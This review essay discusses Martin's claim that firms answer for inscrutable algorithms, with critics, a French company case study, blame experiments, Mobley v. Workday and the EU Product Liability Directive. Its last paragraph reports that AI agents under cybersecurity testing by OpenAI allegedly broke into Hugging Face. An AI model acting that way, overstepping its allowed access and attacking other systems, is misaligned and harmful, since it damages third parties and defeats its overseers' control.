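Lima, Grgić-Hlača and their co-authors warn that building a tool that explains its results, which is roughly what Martin asks of firms, can make responsibility harder to place. They are mainly concerned with explanations that software produces after a decision, such as which fact counted most or what change would have led to a different result. People expect an explanation to give reasons, and software that gives reasons looks like an agent that acted on them. People may then blame the software and overlook the firm.

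The blame can also fall on the decision subject. If a bank's system tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with more collateral, the refusal starts to look like something she could have prevented, even if she had no way to get it. The firm chooses which explanations to show, so it can choose ones that draw attention away from itself. This is a plausible prediction that Lima and colleagues infer from research on how people blame one another and machines, without running an experiment of their own. They recommend models simple enough for people to follow from the start, along with firm regulation.

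The objection also applies to users, and here it challenges Martin's own scheme, which moves responsibility to users who can assess and correct an algorithm's results. A firm might add an explanation, an "override" button and a contract term saying that a person makes the final decision. If that were enough to shift responsibility, Martin's scheme would give firms an easy way to avoid it.

Madeleine Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, as Rubel and his co-authors summarise them, a human operator takes the blame and so protects the larger system. Cooper and her co-authors give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. They say a firm can obscure its responsibility for a misleading design by claiming that the driver misused it.

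Martin can reply that a nominal reviewer does not meet her conditions. In Ferreira's reading, her two features describe how people use an algorithm, not the algorithm itself, so a button that nobody can sensibly press does not count. Ben Wagner, whom Rubel and his co-authors also discuss, suggests checking whether reviewers have too little time, tire of a process that almost never needs them, or lack the training to recognise a bad result. A firm can't claim to have given its customers' staff control if it knows they will have two minutes per case.

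Sometimes, though, the obstacle is the workload rather than the software. A court could buy a tool that its judges are able to question and then give them so many cases that they never do. The court's management, rather than the developer, would then have prevented the judges from taking responsibility. Martin's division between developer and user is too coarse for this case, because "user" covers both the institution that sets the workload and the official who takes the blame. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that organisations increasingly separate judgment from decision-making in this way. If so, the institution should answer for the separation, and the official only for what he or she could have done.

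Much of the dispute between Martin and her critics depends on whether the developer of a particular product could have avoided making it inscrutable, and whether its users had real power to correct its results.

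## How scholars have used the article, and what later evidence and law show

Martin's article has drawn unusual attention for a paper in business ethics. By October 2022, Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, had given it an attention score of 201, compared with an average of 9.8 for the journal. That put it twelfth among the journal's 3,302 tracked publications. Altmetric also lists 789 people who have saved the article in Mendeley, a program for storing research papers. Of the 465 whose field it could identify, about a third work in business and management and one in eight in computer science. These figures measure interest but not agreement, since people also save papers they disagree with.

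In *Algorithmic ethics in corporate contexts*, Barreno-Alcalde, Delso-Vicente and Rivera-Heredia (2026) mapped which works are cited together in 1,437 publications on algorithms and ethics in organisations. They found five works that connect otherwise separate areas of research. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS is one of them and Martin's article is not, so her main example connects these areas more than her argument does. Her article could still matter a great deal within one area.

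Some scholars cite Martin only as background. Giarmoleo (2024), in *What ethics can say on artificial intelligence*, lists her with two other authors who identify ethical issues in the design and use of AI, which does not imply agreement with her view of firms' responsibility. Two groups of management scholars have examined that view more closely, and both criticise it.

### Answering for a system that nobody fully understands

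Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2019), in *Managing Algorithmic Accountability*, agree with Martin that complexity is no excuse. They point out that a corporation has duties concerning its algorithms, unlike a molecule, which has no duty to make its workings clear to scientists. They also repeat Martin's argument that firms would have an incentive to build complicated systems if they could escape accountability by saying that a system was too complicated to explain.

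Martin's argument from inscrutability is strongest when the firm could have designed its product differently. The argument about incentives also covers cases where complexity was hard to avoid, because a firm that expects to be held responsible for an opaque system has a reason to look for a simpler one. However, the incentive argument shows only that a strict rule would be useful. A firm that did its best could still break the rule without deserving blame.

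Buhmann and his co-authors complain that Martin does not explain how accountability could work in practice when a system is opaque and keeps changing. They make the same complaint about a 2002 paper by Danna and Gandy, who wanted companies to tell people how computer systems use their data and to give them a choice about it.

Developers may not understand their own products. Large teams write software, their members come and go, and they copy code from libraries and other projects. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that when a program grows through partly understood patches, its programmer "begins to hope instead of know" what it will do. Machine learning adds rules that no programmer wrote, so people often have to test a system to find out how it behaves. Outsiders may therefore learn very little from published code.

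The criticism is partly fair. In her companion paper, Martin describes features that would let users compare and revise results, but she treats the division of work between people and software as a design decision made by the developer. If the product keeps changing after the sale, someone must continue to check that those features work.

Buhmann and colleagues propose a continuing public debate in place of a single explanation. They say a firm can respond to public concern in three ways: it can try to manipulate what people expect, conform to existing expectations, or debate openly what people should expect. Conforming works only when expectations are clear and stable, which they rarely are for opaque algorithms, so the authors favour open debate. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a rational debate is one in which people give reasons and are willing to change their minds.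 Four principles, which they adapt from work on international governance, serve as a test of whether a debate is of this kind. They apply them to the tools that American courts use to predict offending:

| Principle | What it requires | How the debate about court algorithms measured up |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Anyone whom the algorithm may harm can join the debate. | The press and the courts provided access, but in many cases only after officials had adopted a tool and disputes had arisen. |
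| Comprehension | Participants have the information they need. | Some developers published studies of how valid their results were, but not how they calculated them. |
| Multivocality | All relevant arguments get a hearing. | Most arguments came from developers, defence advocates and campaign groups. |
| Responsiveness | Arguments can change decisions. | There was little evidence either way, though some challenges to results had succeeded. |

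They make several practical suggestions. Trusted experts could inspect a secret algorithm without disclosing it. Audits could continue for as long as the product keeps changing, since a one-off certificate would soon be out of date. A firm can also keep its software simple, as some news agencies did with article-writing programs so that journalists could still answer for the results.

The proposal's weakness is that it relies on reputation. A news organisation that loses its readers' trust loses its business, so it has a reason to take part in such a debate. Northpointe's customers are courts and corrections departments, and defendants with complaints cannot choose a different supplier. Buhmann and his co-authors acknowledge that developers commonly stall or do not respond, and that change often comes only through legal intervention. Their debate therefore needs someone with a duty to take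 part and answer, and Martin gives a reason for that to be the developer.

The wider literature is similarly divided. In *The Present and Future of Accountability for AI Systems*, Bartsch, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,809 publications, partly by looking at which words appear in similar contexts to "accountability". They conclude that information systems researchers tend to treat accountability as a virtue, a willingness to answer for one's conduct, while those in other fields mostly treat it as a mechanism by which a body such as a court can demand answers and impose penalties. Martin argues that the developer owes an answer but leaves open who can demand it. Buhmann and his co-authors design a forum for demanding answers, but it cannot punish a firm that does not take part.

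### Inside a company that built its own algorithms

Martin mostly discusses products already in use. Coron and Porcher's *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (2026) instead describes how staff at a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees built two algorithms in 2016 and 2017. One author worked there as a project manager and did covert research alongside her job. The study draws on her observations, more than 230 internal documents, and interviews with two data scientists. It therefore reports the views of the company's lawyers and managers only from documents and her notes.

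The first algorithm suggested training courses to employees. The company invited 10,000 of them to take part, and about 1,700 agreed. The company had too little information on what people thought of courses they had taken, so the data scientists assumed that someone who spent less than five minutes on a course disliked it and that someone who logged on several times liked it. An employee who found what she needed in four minutes would count as disliking the course. This fits Akrich's idea of inscription well, since a guess about how people behave became part of the software.

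The second algorithm scored job applications by comparing the words in a CV with those in the advertisement. The company received over 100,000 CVs a year, and its data scientists estimated that about two thirds did not fit the job. In one test, they compared the algorithm's top 20 applicants for each job with the recruiters' top 20 and found 84 percent agreement. One data scientist described the remaining disagreement as "socially acceptable". Because the test treated the recruiters' choices as correct, it could not reveal any bias the algorithm had picked up from them.

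The staff disagreed about whether to use data on gender. The lawyers wanted to exclude it because the law prohibits gender discrimination. The data scientists thought including it could help them find and correct bias already in the data. Both sides wanted to be fair but understood fairness differently, and the lawyers and human resources managers decided to leave gender out. The managers also insisted on methods simple enough to explain to employees, even if those methods performed somewhat worse.

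All this supports Martin's claim that design involves moral choices, and it shows that a company can choose a less opaque method if it is willing to accept the trade-offs. But her picture of the developer needs some adjustment. The lawyers limited the data, which limited the methods available to the data scientists, and the managers ruled out methods that were hard to explain. The result was a compromise that no one group had designed as a whole, which is a reason to hold the company responsible for it.

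None of these groups was eager to give an account. Employees complained that too many of the suggested courses were in English. The data scientists blamed the course catalogue and, when others questioned the quality of the results, replied that users make the final decision. Coron and Porcher conclude that people usually prefer to pass accountability on, which they say contradicts what Martin assumed. This objection is weak because Martin's claim is about who ought to give an account, and people can owe one they would rather not give. Coron and Porcher also hold that this company should be accountable for what it built.

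Their findings about job applicants are more troubling for Martin's argument. The company explained the CV algorithm to its recruiters but did not tell applicants it was using one. One data scientist said the only issue concerning applicants was ensuring non-discrimination "in the event of an appeal". A recruiter might be able to assess and correct the algorithm's results while a rejected applicant never learns that software scored her CV. A developer that sold such a tool to other companies could meet Martin's conditions for low responsibility without giving applicants any way to object.

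### What people accept and whom they blame

In their 2022 survey, Martin and Waldman tested whether firms' safeguards make algorithmic decisions seem legitimate. Their scenarios varied in the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the outcome and the safeguards. Common safeguards such as notices and impact assessments did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process helped when the outcome was bad, but neither an appeal nor a good outcome made up for the use of arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

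These results fit Martin's views that people need a way to correct mistakes and that using the wrong facts is a mistake even if the decision turns out well. They cannot show that either view is true, because the survey measured only what people find acceptable. A firm might gain legitimacy from an appeal process that almost never changes a decision.

The public may be less willing to excuse people who use algorithms than many ethicists fear. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether judges attract less blame when they follow an algorithm and more when they depart from it, which would give them a reason to defer to the software. The researchers ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples and registered their predictions beforehand. They found no support for either predicted shift in blame. It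 also made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or another source.

There were exceptions among people who generally trust elites, who blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. They also blamed the judge more for agreeing with it if they thought the judge was abdicating responsibility. The experiments are evidence against the idea that relying on an algorithm protects a decision-maker from blame by the public as a whole. They do not show whether Northpointe or the sentencing court was responsible in Loomis's case, since the public can blame the wrong party. Judges may also defer to a score for reasons unrelated to blame, such as a heavy caseload or a belief that the score is accurate.

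How a firm describes its product may be one such reason. In three experiments reported in *Who Is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) got people to prefer either the algorithm or the human adviser by changing only how they described the two. The descriptions worked by changing how competent each seemed. Northpointe chose to claim that statistical assessments are superior to human judgment, and that claim could therefore affect how far officials defer to a score.

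A small study casts doubt on Martin's suggestion that a risk tool could let judges change an input to see what happens to the score. In *If It Didn't Happen, Why Would I Change My Decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed eight sitting state judges a pretrial risk tool's recommendations, with a similar feature: explanations of how the tool's output would change if facts about the defendant were slightly different. The judges thought aloud as they decided, and the explanations did not alter their decisions. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them, saying that their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

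Eight judges are too few to show how judges in general would react, and a tool that lets judges make the changes themselves might work better. Still, before responsibility moves to users, Martin's scheme would need evidence that they use such features to catch mistakes.

Users may also need help deciding which tools to trust. For *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*, Kluttz and Mulligan (2019) interviewed people who sell or use software that predicts which documents a party must hand over in a lawsuit. The legal professionals said they relied on technical experts to evaluate the software, and increasingly on experts who worked for outside vendors. Kluttz and Mulligan conclude that it is unreasonable to leave the choice of tools to judges and lawyers alone. They want experts to review tools before lawyers adopt them, much as experts review medical products, and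 they want software designed so that lawyers can question and adjust the choices built into it. Their findings support Martin's view that developers control much of what users can do, but they also give the legal profession a task that Martin leaves largely to firms.

### Developers in court

Courts and legislators have taken up similar questions on separate legal grounds. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He is suing Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency but let him argue that it acted as the employers' agent. He alleges that the employers delegated to Workday's software the traditional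 hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday's software discriminates.

Lin and Martin both ask what happens to a responsibility when software takes over a task, but they attach responsibility to different facts. For Lin, a vendor becomes an agent because of what its customers hand over to it, so Workday could be liable even if its software were easy to understand. Martin's most distinctive claim depends on what the software's design prevents people from doing, so it could apply to a vendor whose customers formally make every decision themselves.

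The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals more directly with inscrutability. It counts software as a product and applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must normally prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions, but an opaque design now gives them less protection from liability.

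The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale, which weakens the defence that Matthias offered the maker of his self-adjusting lifts. But it provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, not for discrimination alone. A job applicant rejected by biased software would therefore usually have to rely on other laws.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm that the developer did not choose. In July, AI agents whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state proves this, OpenAI would not be excused by the fact that it did not intend the attack, just as Rubel and his co-authors would not excuse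 a toy company whose staff never chose the robot pet's gallop. In one respect the case is simpler than Loomis's, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and there was no separate user to share the responsibility.
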